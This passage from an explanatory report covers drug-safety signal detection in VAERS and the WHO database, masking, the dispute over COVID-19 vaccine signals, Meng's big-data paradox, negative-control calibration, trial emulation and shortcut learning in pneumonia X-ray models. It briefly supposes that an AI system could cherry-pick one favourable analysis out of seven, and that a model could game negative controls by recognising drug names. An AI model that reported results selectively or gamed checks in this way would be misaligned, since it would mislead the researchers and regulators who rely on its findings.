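| Doctors report half as much about this drug, whatever the event | 10 of 500 | 4.0 |
| News coverage doubles the reports of this event for this drug | 40 of 1,020 | 7.8 |
| Users send in 4,000 extra reports of a minor complaint | 20 of 5,000 | 0.8 |

Under-reporting is therefore fairly harmless if it affects every event equally, because it reduces statistical power without changing the ratio. Uneven reporting distorts the ratio, and reporting can be very uneven. Jablonowski points out that New Hampshire has the highest rate of infant deaths in VAERS relative to its population, but the second-lowest infant mortality in the country according to national statistics. The likely explanation is that people there are unusually diligent about sending in reports.

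Reports about other drugs can also distort the PRR. Suppose one of those drugs is well known for causing the event and accounts for 800 of the 1,000 background cases, but only 2,000 of the background reports. Without that drug, the background falls to 200 cases in 198,000 reports, or about 0.1%, and the PRR for the first drug rises from 4 to about 20. Specialists call this distortion masking. Here it only weakens the signal, but it can hide one completely. If the first drug had 5 reports of the event instead of 20, its PRR would be exactly 1 with the well-known drug in the comparison and almost 5 without it.

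An AI system trained on these reports would learn people's reporting habits along with the effects of drugs. As with confounding, more records would not separate the two.

### Reading cases and counting patients

When a pair passes the screen, a specialist checks whether the drug's label already mentions the side effect, and then reads the reports. The free text in a report may show that the symptoms began before the first dose, or that the patient had another illness that explains them. It may also strengthen the suspicion, for instance if the symptoms stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they resumed it. A person can do all this without repeating the statistical analysis.

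Reading individual case reports works best for events that rarely happen without a drug. According to Jablonowski, by the mid-1990s the only cases of polio paralysis in the United States were related to the oral vaccine, so any new case was itself evidence that the vaccine had caused it. A heart attack in a 60-year-old is much less informative because heart attacks are common at that age anyway.

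Researchers outside the agencies often publish a ratio without reading the cases, and the FDA's public files don't include the free-text accounts. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* criticizes many of these papers for describing the ratio as a risk or claiming that the drug caused the event. It also notes that regulators don't notice most such studies and that later research does not corroborate them.

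Health records supply the count that the reports lack. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and 13 healthcare organisations, holds vaccination dates and later diagnoses for more than 15 million people. Analysts can compare diagnoses in the first 21 days after vaccination with those in the next 21. Everyone in the comparison has had the vaccine, so lasting differences between people who accept vaccines and people who refuse them don't affect the result. But a harm that takes a month to appear will fall in the second period and make the vaccine look protective. Other designs have other biases, and researchers can estimate some of these from a method's errors on negative controls, a technique called empirical calibration.

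Regulators have responded to confirmed harms in different ways. RotaShield left the market. US vaccine advisers kept the polio vaccination programme but in January 1997 switched the first two doses from the oral vaccine to an injected one that cannot cause polio. The EMA added the eye disease to semaglutide's list of side effects and left the drug on sale.

### How well do the detectors work?

Researchers can test a screening method on drug-event pairs whose answers they already know. Khouri and colleagues used a reference set of 399 pairs from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership, a US research programme. The set combines 181 drugs with four events: heart attack, gastrointestinal bleeding, acute liver injury and acute kidney injury. From published studies and drug labels, its compilers judged 165 of the pairs to be true side effects and 234 to be false.

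The team analyzed all 399 pairs in seven ways using the WHO database, which then held 21 million reports. The analyses differed in which reports or comparison drugs they included, and the team chose differences that should have little to do with a drug's actual risk. These are the results for the reporting odds ratio (a Bayesian method gave very similar ones).

| Analysis | True side effects missed (of 165) | False alarms (of 234) |
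|---|---|---|
| Only drugs that the reporter suspected | 59 | 17 |
| Only US reports | 60 | 16 |
| Only reports from health professionals | 71 | 14 |
| Compared only with drugs of a similar type | 86 | 39 |
| Only serious cases | 73 | 13 |
| Only the drug's first five years on the market | 99 | 8 |
| Every drug the patient was taking | 40 | 88 |

Researchers could defend any of these choices in a paper, and the choice often decided the answer. Khouri and colleagues state that almost 60% of the pairs produced a signal in some analyses and not in others, but the true figure may be somewhat lower. All seven analyses gave the right answer for 162 pairs. The other 237 (59%) would include any pairs that all seven got wrong, and judging from the table, there can be at most 48 of those. The answer therefore changed for between 47% and 59% of pairs, so someone who wanted a particular result could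 have got it about half the time by picking the analysis. An AI system could run all seven in moments and report only one that gave the desired result.

Khouri and colleagues found that this disagreement is still useful, because the number of analyses that flag a side effect helps indicate whether it is real. The median true side effect produced a signal in five of the seven analyses, and the median false one in none. For pairs close to the threshold, the probability that the side effect was real ranged from about 30% to 80%, depending on how many analyses had flagged it. In five of the seven analyses, the size of the ratio added no significant information beyond that number. The team recommends that researchers register their plans in advance and publish a whole set of analyses. However, agreement among the seven analyses is not replication, because they all use the same database.

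In 2013, Harpaz and colleagues compared several screening methods on the same reference set, using the FDA's own database, which then had about 5 million reports. According to Khouri and colleagues, Harpaz's team also found that the reporting odds ratio was better at avoiding false alarms than at catching real side effects, but it performed worse overall. The smaller database and narrower definitions of the four events may explain the weaker performance.

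These scores probably overstate how well the methods would work in practice. In the reference set, 41% of the drug-event pairs are real side effects, but the share will be far lower when a regulator screens every drug against every event. With the error rates in the first row of the table, 86% of the alerts in the reference set were correct. If only one pair in 100 were real, the same error rates would make about 8% of alerts correct.

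The side effects in the true pairs were already on drug labels or in published studies, so doctors knew to look for them and had often had decades to report them. Some may have been added to labels because of the same reports that the method searches, which would make the test partly circular. A new side effect has none of these advantages, so the method may be more likely to miss it. When the analysis covered only each drug's first five years on the market, the method missed 60% of the true side effects, compared with 36% for all years, though this comparison is rough because the database starts in 1968 and has no early reports for older drugs. A fairer test would cut the database off at a date before anyone recognised a side effect, then check whether the method would have flagged it.

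### The dispute over COVID-19 vaccine signals

Masking became a political issue in the United States because of COVID-19 vaccines. On 29 April 2026, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations held a hearing, *Unmasked* (2026), on whether health officials had ignored warnings in VAERS. Sen. Ron Johnson's office announced a report by the subcommittee's Republican staff and about 600 pages of government records in *PSI Chairman Johnson Releases Report* (2026). According to Lucas's *Senate Report* (2026), the staff report alleges that officials ignored Ana Szarfman, a senior FDA safety expert who had found dozens of statistically significant signals using a modified method.

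Wiseman (2026), in *Consequences of underestimated statistical safety signals, potential risks and suspected adverse reactions*, told the subcommittee that Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines had masked each other. Wiseman has worked as an expert witness or consultant in legal cases about COVID-19 vaccines, but the technical complaint is sound and can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose that two vaccines each account for 45% of all reports in a year and half of the reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The ratio for each vaccine is 50% to 45%, or about 1.1, far below the FDA's threshold of 2. A vaccine with more than half of all reports could never reach 2 in this calculation, even if every reported case of an event followed it.

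In an October 2023 email quoted by Wiseman, Narayan Nair, who ran the FDA division responsible, says that FDA staff had known of this limitation "before and during the pandemic". He says they had discussed a new tool to adjust for it, but thought it "problematic to use a brand new, possibly unvalidated tool" for vaccines under emergency authorisation. They kept the method they had long used for all vaccines. Another FDA official, David Menschik, had warned colleagues not to read too much into the absence of an alert. In June 2022 Tom Shimabukuro of the CDC said the CDC was not running its own screen because the FDA's method was the "gold standard" and a second one would be "basically redundant".

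Nair's explanation is partly reasonable, since switching methods in an emergency has risks. But the agencies could have avoided most of the problem without a new tool by treating the two vaccines as one product and comparing it with vaccines for other diseases. The CDC did this with the PRR from March to July 2022, more than a year after vaccination began. Wiseman also cites a 2012 technical description of an adjustment for masking. If Nair meant that tool, it was not brand new, though perhaps nobody had validated it on vaccine reports.

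Some of the other accusations are weaker. Jablonowski testified that the CDC had ignored its own operating procedure by not calculating PRRs in the first months. But the passage he quotes calls for doing this "on a weekly basis or as needed", which gave the agency discretion. He also contrasts 743 signals from the CDC's PRR analysis with 320 from the FDA's method, and finds this hard to reconcile with the CDC's statement that the two were "generally consistent" and that the PRR had revealed no additional unexpected safety signals. The gap does not by itself show that anyone missed 423 harms. Jablonowski himself says that the PRR produces many false positives, which is why the FDA shrinks its ratios. Reporting was also uneven, because the emergency authorisations required providers to report deaths and other serious events after a COVID-19 vaccine whether or not they suspected the vaccine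 had caused them.

In the Democratic reply, *Ranking Member Richard Blumenthal Opening Statement*, Blumenthal (2026) said that the report had cherry-picked emails from a debate among scientists looking for ways to detect side effects. He said that nothing in the report linked the vaccines to harms beyond the rare ones officials had acknowledged. He added that officials had openly studied the alleged risk of stroke and that later work had shown it did not exist. Blumenthal accepted that the emails were real but disputed what they meant. They support his reading more than they support the idea of a cover-up, since staff discussed the limitation freely and mentioned it in drafts for publication.

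They also show officials relying on the screen for reassurance it couldn't provide. In 2023 the two agencies planned a paper on whether the vaccines cause tinnitus. Judith Maro, a co-author at Harvard, warned that VAERS data mining would be "mostly useless" for COVID-19 vaccines because reports about them dominated the database. Jablonowski reports that the paper kept the analysis and acknowledged the limitation. The paper's conclusion may well be right, because it also had evidence from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which does not depend on this kind of ratio, but the absence of an alert in VAERS added very little support.

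Myocarditis is the clearest case of a real side effect that masking hid. The FDA's screen never flagged it for Moderna's or Pfizer's vaccine. In a 2022 paper in *Drug Safety*, Harpaz and colleagues, including Szarfman, looked back at seven events for three COVID-19 vaccines. Wiseman reports that with an adjustment for masking and a lower threshold, myocarditis would have stood out for Moderna's vaccine on 5 February 2021 and for Pfizer's on 5 March. The agencies announced a signal on 27 May. But the same adjustment produced hundreds of other signals, and somebody would have had to recognise that this one mattered. Instead, Israel's health ministry alerted the CDC on 28 February that doctors there were seeing many cases in young people soon after vaccination. The agencies still detected the side effect because they had other routes to a signal besides the screen, though they did so later than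 they should have.

Masking has remained a problem since the pandemic. Wiseman cites a 2026 study that found COVID-19 vaccine reports were causing substantial masking in the Dutch and Spanish reporting databases.

### A language model that proposes side effects

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is building a generative AI tool to find patterns in VAERS and propose hypotheses about harm from vaccines. Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool*, a reprint of a WIRED story, found this description in HHS's 2025 list of AI projects, which also said that HHS had not yet deployed the tool. The tool's entry in the 2024 list, *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, gives the narrower purpose of answering reviewers' one-off queries about the data. FDA staff began work on it in December 2023. HHS already listed an FDA machine-learning system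 for detecting excess safety signals as in operation in 2024.

Much of the worry is about how officials would use the results. Experts told WIRED that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, could use the tool's hypotheses to support his position. Paul Offit, a paediatrician and former CDC adviser, described VAERS as a noisy system with no control group, which could at best suggest hypotheses. Leslie Lenert, the founding director of a CDC centre for public health informatics, said that some people in the FDA now treat it as more than exploratory. There is already a precedent for skipping the later stages. Vinay Prasad, as head of the FDA centre that regulates vaccines, reportedly blamed the COVID-19 vaccine for the deaths of at least 10 children in a memo that cited no evidence. The deaths had been reported to VAERS, and FDA staff had already reviewed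 the reports. More than a dozen former FDA commissioners publicly opposed the stricter vaccine rules he proposed in the memo.

Language models also produce convincing false statements, which the WIRED story gives as a reason for people to follow up any hypothesis the tool produces. This is a smaller problem here than in most uses of AI, because a good study in health records will test a hypothesis just as well even if it came from a model's mistake, although a bad hypothesis still wastes the time people spend on it.

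That time is scarce. Jesse Goodman, a professor of medicine at Georgetown University, expects many false alerts and a need for skilled people to follow them up, when the CDC has already lost a lot of staff. Jablonowski cites a slide by Nair that estimates about 20,000 serious reports a year for each reviewer, or one every six minutes in a 40-hour week. A tool that summarised reports accurately could reduce this workload, but one that mainly generated new suspicions would add to it.

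The data are also about to change. In October 2026, HHS (2026) announced actions on vaccine injuries. Aboulenein (2026), in *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, lists a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS, an update of VAERS, and a requirement for electronic health records to capture harm after vaccination. The list does not include the AI tool. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) notes that some medical organisations have questioned how people will perceive the initiative. Jake Scott, a doctor writing in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, argues that the new system will produce worse evidence.

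Recording suspected side effects better in health records could help a lot, because those records also show who was vaccinated and stayed well. Paying for reports is more doubtful. It should reduce under-reporting, but the number of reports would jump for reasons unrelated to safety, and an analyst or a language model would have to allow for that when comparing the years before and after payments began.

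Testing the tool would be harder than testing a ratio. A language model's training data probably includes the drug labels and journal articles that define the well-known side effects, so the model could score well on the 399 pairs without finding anything in the reports. Cutting the database off at an earlier date would not solve this, because the training data would still include what came later. Testers would need side effects that researchers confirmed only after the model's training ended, and there are few of those in any one year.

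## How can hidden bias in vast records be measured?

Adding records shrinks the random error in an estimate but does not reduce bias. Suppose half of a population holds some opinion. A random sample of 1,000 people will typically miss that figure by about 1.6 percentage points, and one of 100,000 by about 0.16, because random error falls with the square root of the sample size. Now suppose people who hold the opinion are more likely to respond, so the average survey result is 53%. With 1,000 responses, the usual 95% confidence interval extends about three points either way and will include the true figure about half the time. With 100,000, it extends 0.3 points either way and will almost never include the true figure.

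Researchers therefore have to measure bias separately, usually by using the same data or the same method to answer a question whose answer they already know.

### What a correlation of 0.005 costs

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error when researchers use the average in their data to estimate the average in a population:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

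Here $f$ is the share of the population in the data, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the data include that person. In a random sample $\rho$ is almost zero, because people are chosen at random. When people decide whether to respond, $\rho$ can be larger.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. He guesses that the late polls together reached up to 1% of the 231 million eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. Suppose that half of all voters supported Donald Trump, and that 0.95% of his supporters responded, against 1.05% of everyone else. The correlation between supporting Trump and responding is then about −0.005, and the size of the error is

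$$0.005 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.99}{0.01}} \times 0.5 \approx 0.025$$

The polls would put Trump at 47.5% instead of 50%, an error of 0.025. A random sample of 400 people has the same typical error, $0.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.025$, so the 2.3 million responses are about as accurate as 400 random ones. An analyst who treated them as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.07 percentage points, and the true figure would be about 76 standard errors from the poll estimate. The correlation is realistic, since Meng estimated one of about this size from a large survey of voters in that election.

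Pollsters normally ignore the size of the population because it barely affects the accuracy of a random sample, but it matters a lot with self-selected data. If 1% of a population of one million responded, with the same correlation, the error would still be 2.5 points. But there would be only 10,000 responses, and the true figure would be five standard errors from the estimate instead of 76. Meng concludes that more self-selected data can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

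Size does help once the data cover most of the population. Meng compares a database covering 80% of a population with a 1% random survey that 60% of people answer. The database gives the better estimate unless its correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. The Danish semaglutide study included its whole target population, so for a simple average $f$ is 1 and this error disappears. Confounding remains, because the formula accounts for who is in the data but not for why two groups of patients differ. The formula also assumes that the recorded answers are correct.

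Nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the sample alone, because everyone in it responded. Meng could calculate it only after the election, by comparing the survey with the result. An AI system trained on the 2.3 million responses would have the same problem, however capable it was.

### A test on vaccination surveys

Surveys of US vaccine uptake could also be checked against a known answer, because the CDC counted the doses. In 2021, *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared the CDC's figures with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

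| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per round | 4 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The smallest survey's 95% intervals included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

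The Facebook survey was off partly because it did not adjust for education or race. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the survey under-represented them by nearly 20 percentage points. But the Census survey adjusted for both and was still far off. Ipsos had recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. Small size alone did not make a survey accurate, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys the team examined also missed the CDC figure.

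*Big data, big problems* (2021), a response to an earlier version of the paper, objects that Meng's framework leaves out errors other than sampling bias and can't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The published paper partly answers this by calculating the correlation from the total error, whatever the cause, and by showing that both big surveys also overstated how fast vaccination was rising. The objection is stronger for comparisons between states. The Facebook survey ranked states poorly in March (a rank correlation of 0.31 with the CDC's figures) but fairly well by May (0.78), when its national estimate was least accurate.

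*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar result from a later comparison in India. A survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated first-dose vaccination rates by an average of 37 percentage points, while one with 2,700 overestimated them by 14.

### Negative controls

Researchers can rarely check a drug study against a count like the CDC's, because nobody can count the illnesses a drug caused. They can instead run the same analysis on negative controls, such as ingrown toenails in a comparison of two blood thinners. Neither drug should cause ingrown toenails, so if the analysis finds more of them among users of one drug, something other than the drug must explain the difference.

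Negative controls have to be exposed to the kinds of bias that could affect the real question. The last digit of a person's zip code causes no disease, but it is a useless control in a study of diet because it has nothing to do with how people live. Other foods are much better controls because what people eat is related to how they live. The geneticists' shuffled data would not work either, because shuffling breaks every connection in the data, including the one between smoking and illness.

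One or two controls are hard to interpret. *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies* (Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a study on childhood diseases and multiple sclerosis that used a broken arm, concussion and tonsillectomy as controls. Two of the three were significantly associated with multiple sclerosis. Readers could conclude that the study was worthless, that only effects larger than those of the controls were believable, or that the two results were bad luck.

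Empirical calibration avoids this choice by using dozens of controls to estimate how large the bias usually is. The analyst works with the logarithm of the risk ratio, which is zero when there is no effect. After allowing for random error in each control's estimate, the analyst calculates the average bias $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$. For a new result with estimate $y$ and standard error $s$, the ordinary test statistic is $y/s$. The calibrated one is

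$$z = \frac{y-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}$$

Suppose a drug appears to raise a risk by about half, a log risk ratio of 0.4, with a standard error of 0.05. The ordinary $z$ is 8, which chance would almost never produce. But if the negative controls scatter around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, then

$$z = \frac{0.4-0.1}{\sqrt{0.25^2+0.05^2}} \approx 1.2$$

The p-value is now about 0.24, meaning that a drug with no effect would produce a result at least this far from the average control about 24% of the time. The next table shows what happens to the same estimate as the database grows.

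| Records | Standard error | Ordinary z | Calibrated z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 0.05 | 8 | 1.18 |
| 4 times as many | 0.025 | 16 | 1.19 |
| 25 times as many | 0.01 | 40 | 1.20 |

With this much bias, no number of records would make the result significant. Even with unlimited data, the estimated risk would have to be about 1.8 times as high to pass the usual threshold, so a 50% increase could never pass.

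### How often harmless drugs look harmful

Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, tested three common study designs by repeating published drug-safety studies in similar databases. A cohort study compared liver injury in people taking isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, and in other tuberculosis patients. A case–control study compared recent use of sertraline, an antidepressant, in people who had bled from the upper gut and in similar people who had not. A self-controlled study compared the same kind of bleeding during each person's time on sertraline and time off it.

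The team then ran each design on drugs that had no known link to the illness, according to their labels, a reference book and published studies. If chance were the only source of error, about 5% of these drugs would have had a p-value below 0.05.

| Design | Harmless drugs with p below 0.05 | After calibration | Risk ratio for the drug of interest | Its calibrated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort (isoniazid) | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 | 4.0 | 0.01 |
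| Case–control (sertraline) | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 | 2.2 | 0.71 |
| Self-controlled (sertraline) | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 | 2.1 | 0.84 |

All three results for the drugs of interest had p-values below 0.001 before calibration. The case–control design gave harmless drugs an average odds ratio of about 2.5, so sertraline's 2.2 was unremarkable. Some of the harmless drugs were poor comparisons, such as sucralfate, which treats ulcers and so is taken by people because their gut may bleed. But removing six such drugs lowered the average only to about 2.1.

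Schuemie and colleagues also used software to extract risk estimates from the abstracts of 4,970 observational studies of medical treatments. By the ordinary test, 82% of the estimates were statistically significant. When the team assumed that bias averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.25, only 38% were. They concluded that at least 54% of findings with a p-value below 0.05 would lose significance.

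This figure is less certain than the results for the three designs because the team assumed the amount of bias in the studies it covers instead of measuring it. The words "at least" are justified only if 0.25 is a low estimate. It was low for the three designs in the table, but in a well-adjusted study that the same group examined later, the standard deviation was only about 0.05. A finding that loses significance may still be true. A reader can't tell which of these results to believe without knowing how each method performs on negative controls.

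### Calibrating the size of an effect

A p-value gives little information about the size of a risk, so the 2018 paper extended the method to confidence intervals. This required positive controls, pairs with a real effect of known size, because a method's bias might be different when an effect exists. Real positive controls are scarce, and doctors who know about a side effect change how they prescribe the drug, so the team made artificial controls. For example, if 100 users of a blood thinner developed an ingrowing toenail, the team doubled the risk by adding 100 simulated cases among users of that drug. It assigned the simulated cases mainly to patients whose records suggested they were prone to the problem, to preserve the confounding visible in the records.

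The team tested calibration on its versions of four published studies. For pairs with no effect, the 95% intervals contained the right answer only 30% to 88% of the time before calibration, depending on the study, and 92% to 98% of the time after it. For artificial fourfold risks, calibration raised the range from 6%–84% to 91%–98%.

Two of the four studies had reached opposite conclusions about dabigatran, a blood thinner. The first, which did not adjust for differences between the patients, implied that dabigatran caused less than half as much gut bleeding as warfarin, an older drug. The second, which matched users of the two drugs on their medical histories, found 28% more bleeding with dabigatran. In the team's versions of these studies, calibration made the first study's interval much wider but hardly changed the second's. A reader with no expertise in blood thinners could use this difference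 to decide which study deserved more trust.

The artificial cases probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because they preserve confounding by recorded factors, such as earlier diagnoses, but not by unrecorded ones. Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may therefore underestimate the bias.

### Does calibration hide real harms?

In *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016), Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen object to routine calibration and would prefer researchers to report random error and bias separately. Calibration assumes that the bias in the result of interest comes from the same normal distribution as the bias in the controls, and nobody knows how often this is true. For example, users of a new drug may differ from users of the older drugs that serve as controls. If the assumption is badly wrong, calibration can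 produce too many false positives. Even when it holds, calibration can cause studies to miss many more real effects.

In *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues replied the same year that the simulations behind this objection were unrealistic. In one of them, nearly all the controls had an odds ratio close to 3, and a sensible researcher who saw that would abandon the study. They agreed that calibration makes a study miss more real effects, but attributed this to the study's design. In a crude comparison of two painkillers, celecoxib and diclofenac, they found that no risk ratio between 0.6 and 2.1 could be significant after calibration. When they matched similar patients, most of the bias disappeared and calibration made little difference. They suggest that anyone mainly worried about missing a harm should still calibrate, but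 accept a higher p-value.

Sertraline shows that the cost is real. Its US label warns of an increased risk of bleeding, so calibration may well have hidden a true side effect in the 2014 study. That does not make the uncalibrated result good evidence, since the same analysis would have accused most harmless drugs as well. Schuemie and colleagues seem right that the remedy is a better design. On the assumption about bias, Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen have the stronger case. The reply relies on a test that leaves out one control at a time and calibrates it with the others. This shows that the controls resemble one another, and the reply concedes that it provides no evidence about pairs outside the set. (Schuemie and Ryan work for Janssen, a drug company, which has an interest in explaining away apparent harms. Calibration weakens apparent benefits in the same way, though, and the team has published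 its code.)

When bias is small, calibration removes false positives with little loss of ability to detect real effects. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, a 2026 study of health records, used 22 negative controls and found that bias typically shifted its estimates by only about 6%. Because the study was so large, 10 of the controls were still significant at a strict threshold of 0.00625. After calibration, none of the controls were significant, and neither were any of the eight skin diseases under study. The study could still have detected a 40% higher risk, for example, if it had enough cases to estimate that risk precisely.

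### When some of the controls are bad

The quality of the controls limits how well calibration works. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* reports simulations in which, because of an unmeasured confounder, 95% intervals contained the true effect only 31% of the time. Calibration raised this to 91% with suitable controls that varied in their bias, but to only 36% with unsuitable ones.

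*The Fine Art of Tolerance* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calibrate when some controls are invalid. The method assumes that the controls form two clusters, each with its own average and spread, and that the larger cluster is valid. It estimates the probability that each control belongs to each cluster, then calibrates with the larger one. In simulations where 70% to 90% of the controls were valid, it usually kept false positives near 5%, while ordinary calibration often did not. It also detected more real effects. When the team applied it to the heart effects of semaglutide and related drugs, most intervals were narrower than with ordinary calibration.

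This is useful if the odd controls are mistakes, such as when a drug turns out to affect an outcome that researchers had thought unrelated. But the paper's definition of an invalid control also includes those distorted by confounding or measurement error, and calibration is meant to measure those distortions. A control with an unusually large bias may be a sign that the estimate for the drug of interest could have one too. Discarding that control would make the study look more reliable than it is. The team does advise researchers to reconsider their controls if the method judges many of them invalid. The simulations also used 100 to 300 controls, whereas Schuemie and colleagues used 50 per study and already found selecting them laborious.

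Whoever chooses the controls can influence the answer, by picking ones whose results scatter widely to dismiss a harm or ones whose results barely scatter to confirm it. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a 2026 guidance paper, suggests ways to set thresholds in advance for judging whether confounding is present. If an AI system made the claim, someone else should choose the controls and mix them with the real questions. A language model might use the names to identify warfarin and ingrowing toenails as unrelated, so the checker would also need to replace drug and disease names with codes. The checker could then count the false findings without understanding how the system reached them.

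### Comparing record studies with randomised trials

Negative controls show how a method performs when there is no effect. To test how well record studies estimate real effects, researchers can imitate a randomised trial using health records and compare the results with the trial's. The largest project of this kind, RCT-DUPLICATE, imitated 32 trials with US insurance claims. The claims came from two commercial databases and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people (*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*). For each trial, the team selected patients who would have met the entry criteria and compared those who started one treatment with those who started the other.

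The project published its main results in *JAMA* in 2023. Across the 32 pairs, the correlation between the trial's result and the imitation's was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely with the claims data, and 0.53 for the other 16. The team divided the trials this way after the main analysis, so the difference may be somewhat exaggerated.

*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* found that three design differences explained most of the variation in the gaps between record studies and the trials that measured hazard ratios. Some trials started treatment in hospital, where insurance claims do not record individual drugs. Some made patients stop a drug they were already taking, which doctors would rarely do in ordinary care. Others tested drugs that take a long time to work, while patients outside trials often stop taking their drugs early. In all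 three cases, the record study estimated a slightly different effect from the trial, so a gap need not mean that confounding had biased the record study. The analysis was exploratory, though, and with about 30 trials it is fairly easy to find three features that fit the gaps well.

Other comparisons also find good but imperfect agreement. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a 2026 review, reports that 69% of imitations met its criterion for agreement with the trial's estimate. A looser criterion, whether the difference could be due to chance, gave 79%, but imprecise studies meet it easily. Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* covers 29 earlier reviews and finds that the typical estimate from records or other observational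 data was only 8% lower than the trial's, but in 43% of comparisons the two estimates differed by a margin it calls extreme.

These figures probably make record studies of new questions look more accurate than they are. *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations* notes that RCT-DUPLICATE chose trials that seemed possible to imitate with the available data, and many had already published their results. An analyst who knows the right answer may, even unintentionally, make choices that lead to it. The 2026 review cites an earlier comparison by Hemkens and colleagues that included only record studies published before the corresponding trials. Those studies exaggerated the treatments' effects on mortality by about 31% on average, although there were only 16 of them.

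Trials themselves are a poor benchmark for rare harms such as semaglutide's eye disease, because they record too few cases.

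## When does accuracy on new patients show that an AI has found a real pattern?

Negative controls and trials test claims that a person can state, such as "this drug causes bleeding". A neural network trained on scans or health records often provides only a score and a rule that people can't read, so the natural test is to run it on new patients. Even if it predicts well for them, the rule may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the intended question. The test can expose the shortcut only if the shortcut fails for the new patients.

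### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems.

| Source | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
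| Indiana University | 3,807 | 1.0% |

Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to go to the radiology department. The team also labelled its cases more liberally, counting any report in which a radiologist said pneumonia was possible.

A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on other patients from those two systems, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Its score was also much lower within each of its own hospitals, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. It did better on the mixture because many of the pairs that the AUC compares were then easy. About 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 79.9% of those without it came from NIH. Suppose someone ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one without looking at any of them. For a random pair, one with pneumonia and one without, this ranking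 is right 73% of the time and wrong 2% of the time. In the other 25% both X-rays come from the same hospital, and each tie counts as half:

$$\text{AUC} \approx 0.73 + \tfrac12 \times 0.25 \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they tried this on the test images.

The network could have used the same trick. When the team trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from, it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal markers that technicians place on patients to show left and right were a strong clue, but the network did not need them. The team divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network could tell images from Mount Sinai's wards apart from those from its emergency department every time. The two departments used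 machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The team noticed the reversal only when people looked through the images.

None of this proves that the pneumonia network relied on which hospital a patient came from. To test that, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia the same in every set and varied only how the cases were divided between the two systems.

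| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on other patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Someone who saw only the middle column would have picked the network with the lowest score in Indiana. The Indiana data had just 39 cases of pneumonia, so luck could explain the differences within the last column, but not the large gaps between the two columns in the unbalanced sets.

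### Why patients from the same hospitals miss the problem

Testing on a random held-out sample of the original data is good at catching overfitting, where a network has in effect memorised quirks of individual training records, because those quirks don't recur in other people. But a random split puts the same hospitals, machines and disease rates on both sides, so a shortcut that relies on them works just as well in the test as in training. A bigger held-out sample only measures the inflated score more precisely. The centenarian study in genetics had the same weakness, since its second group of people probably shared the flawed chip data.

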